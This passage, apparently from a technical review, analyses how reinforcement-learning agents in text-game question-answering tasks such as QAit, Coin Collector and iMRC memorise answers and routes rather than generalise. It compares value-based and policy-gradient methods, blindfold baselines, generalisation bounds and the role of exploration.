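Stored answers are most harmful when the agent's only reward is for answering correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a search takes $k$ more commands. The agent's expected gain from searching, compared with answering at once, is

$$\gamma^k a_1 - a_0$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-command search and perfect reading, the first term is about 0.90. On a new yes-or-no question, $a_0$ is 0.5 and searching adds 0.40. As the agent memorises its practised questions, $a_0$ rises and the gain shrinks. Once $a_0$ passes 0.90, searching reduces the agent's reward. The agent may reach that point before it ever completes a successful search, since the answers are easy to memorise and a search takes a long run of correct commands.

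With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 earned after a ten-command search is worth only 0.35, so the agent would do better to guess immediately, even on a question it had never seen.

QA-DQN avoids this conflict because its command generator is not rewarded for correct answers. Even if the answerer has memorised everything, the command generator still earns the full sufficient-information bonus for stopping with the evidence. Memorisation therefore can't be the main reason its agents seldom gathered evidence on attribute questions. The results with unlimited fixed-map games support this, since DQN could not memorise answers to games that never repeated, yet its evidence score in training was only 0.034. A better explanation is that the agent earns the bonus only at the end of a chain of commands that it almost never completes by accident.

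In QA-DQN, memorising answers harms the answerer. Once the answerer can predict every training answer from the question alone, its training error is close to zero, so further training does little to make it use the evidence. On existence questions in new houses, a policy-gradient agent trained on one house had a higher evidence score than DQN (0.217 against 0.124) but lower accuracy (58.4% against 62.8%). Toledo suspected that the agent had become better at finding evidence while its answerer still relied on what it had memorised.

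The sufficient-information bonus is also flawed because it rewards a remembered route as much as a search. When the agent trains on ten houses, the remembered route is usually shorter, so discounting makes its return slightly higher. The bonus removes the incentive to stop early with a memorised answer but leaves the incentive to memorise routes. Rewarding intermediate steps, as Yuan and colleagues propose, would help an agent discover the longer experiments, but in a small set of houses it could memorise the way to those rewards too.

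The command generator's other reward, the episodic discovery bonus, gives the agent 1 whenever it receives an observation it has not yet seen in the current episode. This gives the agent a reason to leave the backyard long before it has learned what to look for, but the bonus rewards any kind of novelty. Toledo describes it as covering new places and new contents of the player's inventory, so an agent can earn it by picking up an apple when the question is about a can of soda. In a house where it has trained repeatedly, the agent can also learn a fixed list of commands that earns the same bonuses every time.

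An agent can earn more reward from exploring than from finding evidence. In Furman's recordings of random play on fixed-map location questions, the highest total reward in an episode was 4.1. At most 1 of that can come from evidence, so at least three quarters came from exploring.

The trade-off is easy to see in Furman's agent because the user sets its target reward at the start. If the target is 5, finding the soda leaves 4 still to collect, and the network may keep exploring as if it hadn't found the soda. If the target is too low, the agent can reach it through discovery rewards before it has found any evidence. For location questions, a target of 2 worked best on both kinds of map. Existence questions needed a higher target, presumably because the agent has to see more of the house.

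### Testing with the question alone

The simplest way to detect stored answers is to hide the environment and ask only the question. Researchers call a model tested this way a *blindfold baseline*. If it does well, the questions can't be measuring how well an agent gathers evidence.

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested baselines that see only the question, on a task in which an agent moves through a simulated house, sees it in first-person view and answers questions such as "What color is the car?" One baseline looks up the question in the training set and gives its most common answer. It scored 48.5%, which was better than the best navigating agent when that agent started 30 steps from the object (46.2%) or 50 steps away (44.3%), but worse than when it started 10 steps away (53.6%). A simple classifier that averaged the words of the question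 did better than the lookup table.

This was possible because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and many questions had one very common answer. For example, Thomason and colleagues note that about half of the bathtubs asked about are grey. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scores only 17.2%, so comparing the agents with that baseline would have made them look far more successful than they were.

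These models stored a different kind of fact from QAit's agents. Bathtubs are often grey across the simulated houses, so knowing this helps in new ones, whereas ghargh is edible in only one house. A blindfold baseline that does well on held-out questions therefore shows that the dataset is biased, while one that does well only on training questions shows memorising. Researchers have to run the baseline on both sets to tell the two apart.

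Yuan and colleagues cite the blindfold results as their reason for giving objects made-up names in attribute questions. The names prevent the agent from using memorised links between names and answers on the test set, but not in training, where a house keeps the same names each time the agent practises in it. If the program renamed the objects each time it loaded a house, those links would stop working in training too. The agent could still remember where the edible object was, but it would have to go there to find out whether that object was the ghargh.

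Thomason and colleagues' results show how well randomisation can work. In one of their two question-answering datasets, IQUAD V1, the designers randomised the scenes so that the same question has different answers in different scenes. A network that received only the question scored 41.7% in unfamiliar scenes, the same as the most-common-answer baseline, while the full network scored 88.3%, which is 46.6 points higher. In the dataset with the grey bathtubs, the question-only network scored 48.8%. The full network scored 64.0%, only 15.2 points higher, even though it saw the last images along a perfect route to the object.

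Researchers still use the method with current models. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, a 2026 benchmark of planning from video, models without the video averaged 22–26% on four-choice questions, about the same as guessing. *HumanVQA* (2026) found much more leakage, with models scoring 49–60% on its questions without the image and 57–94% with it. *HumanVQA* then repeated its main analysis using only the questions that each model had missed without the image. The same filter would work for an agent that explores, although pretrained models may know an answer from general knowledge without having practised the question.

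Stored routes can be detected by hiding the environment from the part of the agent that chooses where to go. Hiding it only from the part that answers the question doesn't detect them, because an agent following a stored route still finds the evidence. Thomason and colleagues tested agents that follow written directions through images of real homes. When the agents had practised only on perfect routes, the one given directions but no images reached its destination in unfamiliar homes 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. When the agents followed their own choices during training, and so saw what happened after a wrong turn, the full agent reached 21.8% and the one without images fell to 13.9%.

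## How the number of training items changes what is learned

QAit's agents trained for about 200,000 episodes regardless of how many houses were in the training set, so agents with fewer houses returned to each one more often. An agent with one house entered it about 200,000 times, while an agent with ten houses entered each about 20,000 times and an agent with 500 houses entered each about 400 times.

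Each house has many questions, though, and an agent can memorise an answer only after seeing the question. A fixed-map house has up to about 240 attribute questions, so an agent trained on one house sees each question about 830 times on average. The average falls to 83 with ten houses, 8 with 100 and 1.7 with 500. If the generator picks questions at random, an agent trained on 500 houses will never see about a fifth of its questions.

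Some questions probably come up much more often than these averages. Toledo and colleagues counted 242 yes and 258 no answers in the fixed-map attribute test set. Only a few things in a house are sharp or give off heat, so pairing objects and attributes at random would produce mostly no answers. The real generator must therefore pick questions whose answer is yes more often than random pairing would, and an agent in a small set of houses will see those questions more often than the rest.

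Even an agent that sees a question only once or twice may train on its answer often enough to memorise it. The value-based agents update their networks two to four times per episode, so if every update draws 64 saved examples, each example is used 128 to 256 times on average.

Repetition alone doesn't determine how much an agent memorises. A house supplies at most one location question per object, so with 100 houses each location question comes up about 74 times. DQN answered only 49.8% of these correctly in training. It answered 83.8% of the attribute questions correctly, even though each came up only about eight times, because a yes or no is easier to store than a route.

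### Estimating the memorised share

Training accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much an agent has memorised. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the yes-or-no questions it meets, and guesses the rest. It gets all of the first group right and half of the second, so its training accuracy $a$ is

$$a = m + \frac{1-m}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = 2a - 1$$

The table applies this to DQN's fixed-map attribute results.

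| Training houses | Meetings per question | Training accuracy (%) | Memorised share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 830 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 420 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 8 | 83.8 | 68 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 70.0 | 40 |
| Unlimited | almost no repeats | 56.2 | 12 |

The estimate assumes that the agent almost never finds the evidence, which is reasonable here because DQN's evidence scores in training were 0.019 with 100 houses and 0.015 with 500. It also assumes that the agent gets exactly half of the other questions right, which is less certain. The last row should be zero, because with unlimited houses there is nothing to memorise, but it isn't, so something other than stored answers must be raising accuracy slightly. If the agent gets 56.2% of its unmemorised questions right instead of 50%, the shares for 100 and 500 houses fall to 63% and 32%. The formula fails on random maps,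 where it gives a memorised share of 62% for the DQN agent that scored 81.2% in training on houses that never repeated.

The formula also cannot distinguish firm memories from vague ones. An agent that knows 68% of the answers for certain and guesses the rest has the same accuracy as one that leans towards the right answer on every question and is right 84% of the time.

As the training set grows, the agent memorises a smaller share of the answers but a larger number of them. If all questions come up equally often, DQN memorised about 2,400 answers with ten houses, 16,000 with 100 and 48,000 with 500. The agent with ten houses was therefore limited by the number of questions, not by its capacity to memorise answers.

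A balanced yes-or-no answer takes one bit to store, so all the attribute answers for ten houses fit into 300 bytes. Yuan and colleagues give the sizes of QA-DQN's layers but no total. By a rough count, the network has well over 100,000 adjustable numbers, excluding the fixed word vectors. Even at one bit per number, that is enough to store the ten-house answers 40 times over, although the network uses some of this capacity to tell "ghargh" from thousands of other invented words. With 500 houses, the answers take 120,000 bits, so the size of the network may start to matter. The small number of times the agent encounters each training item may matter too.

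The estimate also helps answer the earlier question of whether the answerer trained on examples without evidence. If the program saved only examples with evidence, as Toledo's description may mean, an evidence score of 0.019 would yield about 3,800 of them in 200,000 episodes, while 100 houses have about 24,000 attribute questions. Even if every saved example concerned a different question, the agent could have memorised at most 16% of the answers and reached a training accuracy of 58%, but it reached 83.8%. Unless a small fraction of the questions made up most of the training, the answerer must have learned from examples without evidence.

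### A limit on the gap

Statistical learning theory puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap, and the limit depends on the number of separate training items. Take a policy that someone has fixed before drawing any items, and score it between 0 and 1 on each. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average score on $N$ independently drawn items differs from its average over the whole distribution by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

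$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.43 with 10 items, 0.14 with 100 and 0.06 with 500.

Training makes the problem harder because it picks a policy after seeing the items, and may pick one that suits those particular items by luck. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that training could produce, and suppose it is finite, with $|\Pi|$ members. The limit now has to hold for every member at once. Adding up the probabilities of failure gives

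$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a single policy, $\ln|\Pi| = 0$, which gives the first formula again. For a policy fixed in advance, it limits the gap on attribute questions to 43 points with ten houses and 6 points with 500. DQN's gaps were larger, at 48 and 17 points, because training had fitted the agent to its houses. An unlucky draw of houses is an unlikely explanation for gaps of this size.

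$N$ counts distinct items because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws. Replaying a house gives no new information about houses outside the training set, so ten houses played 20,000 times each still count as ten draws. Questions about the same house are not fully independent either, since they share its layout and objects, so the number of houses is the safer choice for $N$.

The bound is far too loose to predict anything about neural networks. Suppose $\Pi$ contains a policy for every way of assigning yes or no to $N$ training questions. Then $\Pi$ has at least $2^N$ members, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is at least $N \ln 2$, and the bound never falls below $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2} \approx 0.59$, however large $N$ is. A policy that memorises every training answer and guesses on new yes-or-no questions has a gap of 0.5, so the bound cannot rule it out.

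The limit is much looser for an actual network. With 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 2.2 million. The limit on the gap for 500 items is then about 47, even though no gap can exceed 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 110 million items. The calculation covers every setting the network could have, including settings that training would never reach. Training may strongly favour settings that also work on new items, and in some text games a few hundred items have been enough.

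### Other text games

The clearest success is *Coin Collector*, a simpler game that several of QAit's designers had built a year earlier. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) placed the player at one end of a chain of rooms and a coin at the other. The only commands that work are moves in the four compass directions and "take coin". Easy games have no side rooms, medium games have one dead end attached to each room on the path, and hard games have two per room. A game's level is the length of the shortest route to the coin.

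Agents trained on between 1 and 500 level-10 games were tested on unseen games from level 5 to level 30. After training on 500 easy games, agents with and without a recurrent memory solved unseen level-30 games almost perfectly, though those with the memory needed fewer games to generalise. A route memorised from a level-10 game is much too short to complete a level-30 game, so these agents must have learned a rule. In easy games, the rule can be as simple as never going back the way they came.

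Every type of agent memorised the 500 hard training games, but only some did well on new ones, while others had learned mostly the routes through the training games. Past a certain point, further training raised the training reward while the test reward fell. The best agent was nearly perfect on new games. Yuan and colleagues examined its commands and found that it backed out of dead ends and otherwise tried the exits in anti-clockwise order. This rule always leads to the coin because the maps contain no loops. The agent had no recurrent memory and needed only its previous command to follow the rule.

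The hard-mode result needs some caution because Toledo and colleagues could not reproduce it with the original program. They left that mode out of their own experiments. On easy and medium games, they found that neither DQN nor REINFORCE performed adequately after training on one or ten games. Each test set has only ten games, so an agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of winning all ten.

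Experiments with cooking games show more clearly why the gap shrinks. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (2020), Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on 20 or 100 TextWorld games in which the player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them. Their agent, GATA, maintains a belief graph, which stores a number for its confidence in each possible relation between things, such as the knife being on the counter. It first learns how to update this graph by training on recordings of other cooking games, then learns to choose commands using a form of Double DQN. The comparison agent is trained in the same way but reads only the current text.

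The table gives training scores first and test scores second, as percentages of the available points. It uses the version of GATA with the best average test result. Games at levels 1 and 2 take place in one room, and those at levels 3 and 4 in several.

| Level | Text only, 20 games | Text only, 100 games | GATA, 20 games | GATA, 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 / 66.2 | 63.4 / 62.5 | 90.9 / 68.8 | 67.1 / 62.5 |
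| 2 | 36.9 / 26.0 | 33.2 / 32.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 33.1 / 33.0 |
| 3 | 69.3 / 16.7 | 66.1 / 38.3 | 66.1 / 41.7 | 73.6 / 46.7 |
| 4 | 31.5 / 18.2 | 31.9 / 17.7 | 31.3 / 17.7 | 29.9 / 25.9 |
| Mixed | 61.2 / 27.9 | 55.2 / 34.6 | 58.8 / 27.0 | 51.2 / 33.4 |

At level 1, training on more games shrinks the gap between the text-only agent's training and test scores from 24.6 points to 0.9, but only because its training score falls. Its test score doesn't improve. At level 3, its training score barely moves while its test score more than doubles, so there the agent learned something from the extra games that transfers. Averaged over the five rows, its gap falls by 14 points, of which 8 come from lower training scores and 6 from higher test scores. These gaps are approximate because the training scores are the highest reached during training, the test scores come from the version that did best on a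 separate validation set, and levels 1 to 4 have only 20 test games each.

What the agent can observe also matters. After training on only 20 level-3 games, GATA scored 41.7% on new games, slightly more than the text-only agent scored after training on 100. Adhikari and colleagues also tested agents that received the game's true and complete graph. At level 3, the four versions that relied on this graph alone scored above 90% in training, whether they trained on 20 games or 100. On new games, they scored between 27% and 47% after training on 20 games, and between 63% and 70% after training on 100. So even agents with complete information could master 20 games and still often fail on new ones.

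Another way to get more from a small training set is to remove details that let an agent recognise a particular game. In *Bootstrapped Q-learning with Context Relevant Observation Pruning to Generalize in Text-based Games*, Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent in the usual way, which typically led to overfitting. They used the command words this agent preferred to decide which words in the observations were relevant, deleted the rest, and trained a second agent on the shortened text. The second agent generalised better to unseen TextWorld games than earlier methods did, with 10 to 20 times fewer training games.

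All of these experiments drew training and test games from one generator. Zelinka (2018), in *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, tried a much harder test with six human-written games in which the player picks from a list of actions. The agent trained on five of them and was tested on the sixth. Its score on the sixth game stayed flat throughout training, whichever game was left out.

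Vocabulary was part of the reason, since between 33.7% and 92.3% of each game's words appeared in any of the others. Zelinka thought the games' different aims mattered more, because a choice that earns a reward in one story may be a bad one in another. The bound above does not apply here because the sixth game is not drawn from the same distribution as the other five. Adding more such games would help only if they shared some procedure.

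When the agent went on to practise on the sixth game, its earlier training mostly slowed it down. The exception was *The Red Hair*, which had 92.3% shared vocabulary and where the agent found the best policy immediately. Training on all six games together clearly helped on one game, *Machine of Death*, which has three separate storylines. The agent's average reward there rose from about 15.4 when it practised that game alone to 21.0, close to the estimated maximum of 21.4. Zelinka suggests that the other games kept the network from fitting too closely to two of the storylines. Because the agent had practised *Machine of Death*, this result doesn't show whether joint training helps on new games.

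### What more houses do not fix

Held-out accuracy on QAit's attribute questions never rose above guessing, however many fixed-map houses the agents trained on. This was true even for REINFORCE, whose accuracy on new location questions rose from 23.0% with ten houses to 94.8% with 500.

Extra houses make memorising less rewarding, but an agent also needs some successful experiments to learn from, and random play rarely produces one. Suppose the agent is already next to a portable object and, to find out whether it is edible, must take it and later try to eat it. If only one of the roughly 8,400 word combinations works for each step, the chance of entering both correctly on a given pair of turns is about 1 in 70 million. An episode of 80 turns contains 3,160 such pairs, so a player typing at random would complete the experiment about once in 22,000 episodes, or nine times in the whole of training.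 All nine successes would happen in the same house if there were only one, but almost certainly in nine different houses if there were 500.

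## Why the learning algorithm matters

With 500 training houses, the best of QAit's value-based agents answered 22.4% of new location questions correctly. Toledo and colleagues kept that agent's encoder and question answerer but trained its command generator with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and reached 94.8%. In iMRC, the task with hidden documents, however, a value-based agent does much better than a policy-gradient one. The type of algorithm alone therefore doesn't predict how well an agent will handle new questions.

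### REINFORCE in the same houses

REINFORCE compares the return after each command with a baseline, and Toledo and colleagues added a small network to predict that baseline. They also made the choice of each word in a command depend on the words before it, which helped only slightly in a small comparison.

The new agent draws each word at random according to its learned probabilities, whereas a value-based agent in a test always takes the command with the highest estimate. Toledo and colleagues also gave the agent a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

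$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An even choice between two words has an entropy of about 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.06. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives. Because the experiment made all these changes at once, it can't separate the effect of the update rule from that of choosing commands at random.

The table gives the REINFORCE agent's fixed-map accuracy as percentages, with training first and held-out second. The last column gives the best held-out location score among the three value-based agents.

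| Training houses | Location | Existence | Attribute | Best value-based, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 16.8 | 100 / 58.4 | 100 / 51.4 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 100 / 23.0 | 97.6 / 65.4 | 99.6 / 49.8 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 98.8 / 78.6 | 94.0 / 89.8 | 95.8 / 53.0 | 19.4 |
| 500 | 99.0 / 94.8 | 96.4 / 94.8 | 74.8 / 46.6 | 22.4 |
| Unlimited | 98.6 / 98.0 | 93.2 / 90.2 | 55.2 / 46.2 | 28.0 |

REINFORCE does not prevent memorising. With ten houses, its gap between training and held-out accuracy on location questions is 77.0 points, against 47.4 for DQN. From 100 houses on, REINFORCE's gap closes because held-out accuracy rises while training accuracy stays near 99%. DQN's gap shrinks mostly because its training accuracy falls.

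Much of REINFORCE's advantage on new questions is already present in training. With unlimited houses, DQN answered only 30.0% of location questions correctly during training, so it had little skill to carry over. A fair test of generalisation would compare agents that do equally well in training. The location results allow that only with one house, where DQN reached 97.2% and REINFORCE 100%. On new questions, they scored 12.2% and 16.8%, no better than always answering "shed". The results show that REINFORCE can learn to search when it has enough houses, and that the value-based agents mostly fail to learn this.

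REINFORCE also learned faster. *Policy-based & Environment Dynamics Model* reports that, with 500 houses, it needed about 30,000 episodes to match value-based agents trained for 200,000. It also updated its network only once per episode, while they updated theirs two to four times. It did less well on random maps, answering 57.0% of new location questions correctly with 500 houses and 73.8% with an unlimited supply. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to the larger houses, which can have twice as many rooms.

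Changing the algorithm did not change held-out accuracy on attribute questions. The agent's evidence score in new houses never exceeded 0.060, so it almost never completed the necessary experiment. But it memorised more than DQN did. With 100 houses, its training accuracy of 95.8% corresponds to a memorised share of about 92% by the earlier formula $m = 2a - 1$, compared with 68% for DQN.

Toledo also trained an extra component to infer each command from the texts before and after it, so that the encoder would learn more about how the games work. With one training house, this raised the REINFORCE agent's accuracy on new existence questions from 58.4% to 63.0%, and on new location questions from 16.8% to 18.2%. Differences this small could be due to chance. With 500 houses, the extra component lowered location accuracy from 94.8% to 74.8%. Toledo suggests using it only when varied training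 games are unavailable, but even then it helped much less than adding more houses did.

### The same comparison in Coin Collector

Toledo and colleagues repeated the comparison in Coin Collector, where a coin lies at the end of a chain of rooms. In easy games, which have no dead ends, REINFORCE matched or beat DQN on test games of every route length. REINFORCE's best test score after training on 100 games was about the same as DQN's after 500. DQN's test scores also tended to fall as training continued, while REINFORCE's were steadier.

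In medium games, which have one dead end per room, DQN initially did better overall because REINFORCE learned nothing from 500 games. REINFORCE failed because Toledo and colleagues had kept the original experiment's discount factor of 0.5, which makes a coin ten commands away worth about 0.001. Raising the factor to 0.9 made the same coin worth 0.35 and reversed the ranking, with REINFORCE clearly outperforming DQN on all the medium test sets. This is weaker evidence than the results from the easy games because it compares a retuned REINFORCE with DQN results from the original setting.

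Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that two text environments are too few, and that confirming the difference would require testing more algorithms from both families. An experiment from a few years earlier, iMRC, suggested the opposite.

### The opposite result in iMRC

Yuan and colleagues built iMRC from two existing collections of questions about documents, SQuAD and NewsQA. The agent sees the question and the first sentence of the document, and has up to 20 steps to find the answer. In easy mode it can move to the next or previous sentence, search for a word, or stop. In hard mode it can only search or stop. Depending on the setting, the search word must come from the question, from the question and the text in view, or from the whole vocabulary, which has 109,689 words for SQuAD and 200,000 for NewsQA. A memory holds the last one, three or five sentences.

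There are 82,441 training questions in the SQuAD version and 92,550 in the NewsQA version. Yuan and colleagues trained one agent with A2C and another with a method they call DQN, which is actually Rainbow. Each agent played up to a million episodes, about 12 per SQuAD question. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $p$ is the share of the agent's words that are in the correct answer, and $r$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the agent gives, then

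$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

The A2C and DQN agents reportedly did comparably well in training, but A2C did much worse on new questions. In easy mode with question words and a memory of five sentences, A2C scored 0.386 on SQuAD and DQN scored 0.666.

Yuan and colleagues also report the F1 score on only those questions where the agent stopped with the answer in view. Dividing the overall F1 by this score gives roughly the share of questions on which the agent found the evidence. The estimate assumes that an agent without the answer in view scores zero, which is nearly true because it has to pick its answer from the visible text. Each cell in the table gives the overall F1, the F1 with evidence and the estimated share, in that order.

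| Setting | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, easy, question words, memory 1 | 0.245 / 0.493 / 0.50 | 0.575 / 0.770 / 0.75 |
| SQuAD, easy, question words, memory 5 | 0.386 / 0.478 / 0.81 | 0.666 / 0.716 / 0.93 |
| SQuAD, hard, question words, memory 5 | 0.158 / 0.435 / 0.36 | 0.551 / 0.739 / 0.75 |
| SQuAD, hard, any word, memory 1 | 0.161 / 0.444 / 0.36 | 0.264 / 0.728 / 0.36 |
| NewsQA, easy, question words, memory 5 | 0.333 / 0.490 / 0.68 | 0.360 / 0.620 / 0.58 |
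| NewsQA, hard, question words, memory 5 | 0.164 / 0.520 / 0.32 | 0.353 / 0.613 / 0.58 |

In hard mode, the A2C agent probably did not search. Its estimated share is 0.36 on SQuAD in all nine combinations of memory size and search vocabulary, and between 0.31 and 0.32 on NewsQA. If the agent had moved around the document, a memory of five sentences would have contained the answer more often than a memory of one. It most likely never left the first sentence, which contains the answer to about a third of the questions. DQN seems to have done the same in some of the settings where it could search for any word.

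In easy mode, the A2C agent did search, and its main weakness was reading. In the setting where it scored 0.386 and DQN scored 0.666, matching DQN's success at finding evidence would raise A2C's score only to about 0.44, while matching DQN's reading would raise it to about 0.58. On NewsQA with the same settings, A2C found the evidence more often than DQN but still scored lower.

This is surprising because both agents train the reading component with supervised learning. One possible reason is that the component trains only on examples where the answer is in view when the agent stops, so an agent that mostly stops on the first sentence gives it a narrow set of examples. In any case, the A2C agent's lower scores on new questions can't be due entirely to memorised routes.

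### Why the two tasks disagree

The size of the action space does not explain the reversal. QAit has about 8,400 possible commands, while an iMRC agent whose searches are limited to words from the question has about a dozen in hard mode. A2C did far worse than DQN with this small set (0.158 against 0.551 on SQuAD), and the gap in hard mode was smallest when the agents could search for any of 109,689 words. A large action space seems to harm both algorithms.

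The larger number of training questions is also an unlikely explanation. If having many questions favoured value-based methods, they should have caught up with REINFORCE in QAit's unlimited setting, but there they reached 28.0% on new location questions, while REINFORCE reached 98.0%.

The variants may matter more. Toledo and colleagues' REINFORCE agent learns from complete returns, while A2C relies on a learned estimate of how good each state is. Rainbow's refinements to DQN can't be enough, since Rainbow did poorly in QAit. The A2C agent may also have had unsuitable settings, as REINFORCE did in the medium Coin Collector games.

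Yuan and colleagues suspect that the algorithm matters because it affects exploration. The noise in Rainbow's network makes their DQN agent vary its actions. A2C explores only by sampling from its own action probabilities, so if one action becomes very likely, the agent rarely tries any other.

The apparent failure to leave the first sentence fits this explanation. The only reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for iMRC is for stopping with the answer in view. An agent that stops immediately earns it on about 36% of SQuAD questions. An untrained agent with a memory of one sentence that wanders through a five-sentence paragraph and stops at random would have the answer in view only about 20% of the time, and discounting would reduce its reward further. A2C would therefore start by learning to stop. Its entropy bonus has a weight of only 0.01, so with 14 commands it adds at most 0.026 per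 step. QAit's agents also receive the discovery bonus, which encourages them to leave the first room.

Random commands are also much more useful in iMRC than in QAit. In iMRC's easy mode, moving to the next or previous sentence always works, so an occasional random action reveals something new. A QAit game accepts only about eight of the 8,400 possible commands at any moment. If a tenth of DQN's commands are random, an 80-command episode contains eight random commands, and the game accepts one of them roughly every 130 episodes. REINFORCE samples from what it has learned, so once it favours commands that work, it mostly explores among those. This could explain why value-based exploration works better in iMRC and policy-gradient exploration works better in QAit, but confirming it would take a controlled experiment.

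There is direct evidence that exploration can affect performance on new items. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two Q-learning agents on a grid of five by five squares. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. One agent explored by occasionally acting at random. The other chose the action with the highest value of

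$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in square $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Both agents learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the second reliably found the best route, while the first did worse and its results varied widely. Both stored their estimates in a table, so a neural network's way of representing the grid can't be the cause. The first agent had simply learned too little about squares that it didn't need in training.

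Jiang and colleagues then built a value-based method for neural networks, called EDE, which trains several sets of value estimates and explores where they disagree. It reached the best results at the time on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Value-based methods can therefore generalise well, and the poor results in QAit may be due more to the particular agents tested than to their being value-based.

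### Getting stuck, and the value of hedging

Toledo and colleagues found that the value-based agents often got stuck in the test games. Suppose an agent's preferred command has no effect in a new house. The text stays the same, so the agent chooses the same command again, and may repeat it until its 80 commands run out. An agent that samples its commands can escape. If it has a 10% chance of choosing a useful command at each step, the probability that it is still stuck after 40 steps is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%.

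Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that this is part of a more general problem. They trained a DQN agent to name the type of clothing in an image, using 10,000 training images and ten possible labels. After a wrong guess, the agent could try again on the same image, up to 20 times. It learned to give one fixed label for each image, which worked in training. But if its first guess on a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess on every try. Two other versions did equally well in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

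The same thing can happen when an agent searches a house for a can of soda, which is in one of three rooms off a hallway. The agent loses a point for each wrong room it enters, returns to the hallway after each mistake, and has at most 20 tries. It remembers the right room in a house it has practised in. In a new house, the description of the hallway implies a 2/3 chance that the soda is in one particular room and a 1/6 chance for each of the others. The table gives the average number of points each policy loses.

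| Policy | Practised house | New house |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter the likeliest room | 0 | 6.7 |
| Enter the likeliest room half the time, each other room a quarter | 1 | 1.7 |
| Enter each room a third of the time | 2 | 2 |
| Start with the likeliest room and never repeat one | 0 | 0.5 |

The first policy is perfect in practised houses. In new ones, it is wrong a third of the time and loses all 20 points each time, an average loss of 6.7 points. Even choosing rooms blindly does better there. The second policy hedges, so it loses a point on average in practised houses but does much better than the first in new ones.

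The last policy is the best in new houses and ties for best in practised ones, but it requires the agent to remember which rooms it has tried. Training doesn't reward remembering, because the agent's first choice is always right. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, without this memory and with no discounting, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the option is correct. Here the square roots of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, which gives the second policy.

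Ghosh and colleagues call the general version of this problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of partial observability. "Epistemic" means that what is hidden here is hidden by the agent's lack of knowledge. After training on data $D$, many environments $M$ may still be consistent with what the agent has seen. A test episode works as if someone drew one of these at random and didn't tell the agent which. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the expected return at test is

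$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of each environment given the training data. Ordinary training maximises the return on the training items alone, where the agent can learn exactly what to do.

A new item can be partially observable in this sense even when all the information is visible. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a map, which identifies the right enclosure in every zoo, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly.

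QAit is partially observable even in training, and the input to QA-DQN's command generator goes back no further than its previous command. An agent like this may need to choose at random to avoid going in circles, which would help explain why the value-based agents did poorly even with unlimited houses. Random choice isn't always necessary, though, since a DQN agent with no recurrent memory found a fixed rule that explored the whole map in Coin Collector.

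Adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem in general. An agent looking for a soda should go straight to it in a house it knows and hedge only when it is uncertain, but an ordinary entropy bonus rewards randomness equally in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with this bonus can do arbitrarily worse than the best one.

LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. On four Procgen games, LEEP was compared with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, which also had an entropy bonus. LEEP scored higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. After training on only 50 maze levels, PPO did worse on new mazes than it had before any training, while LEEP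 did not.

### Values that depend on the particular item

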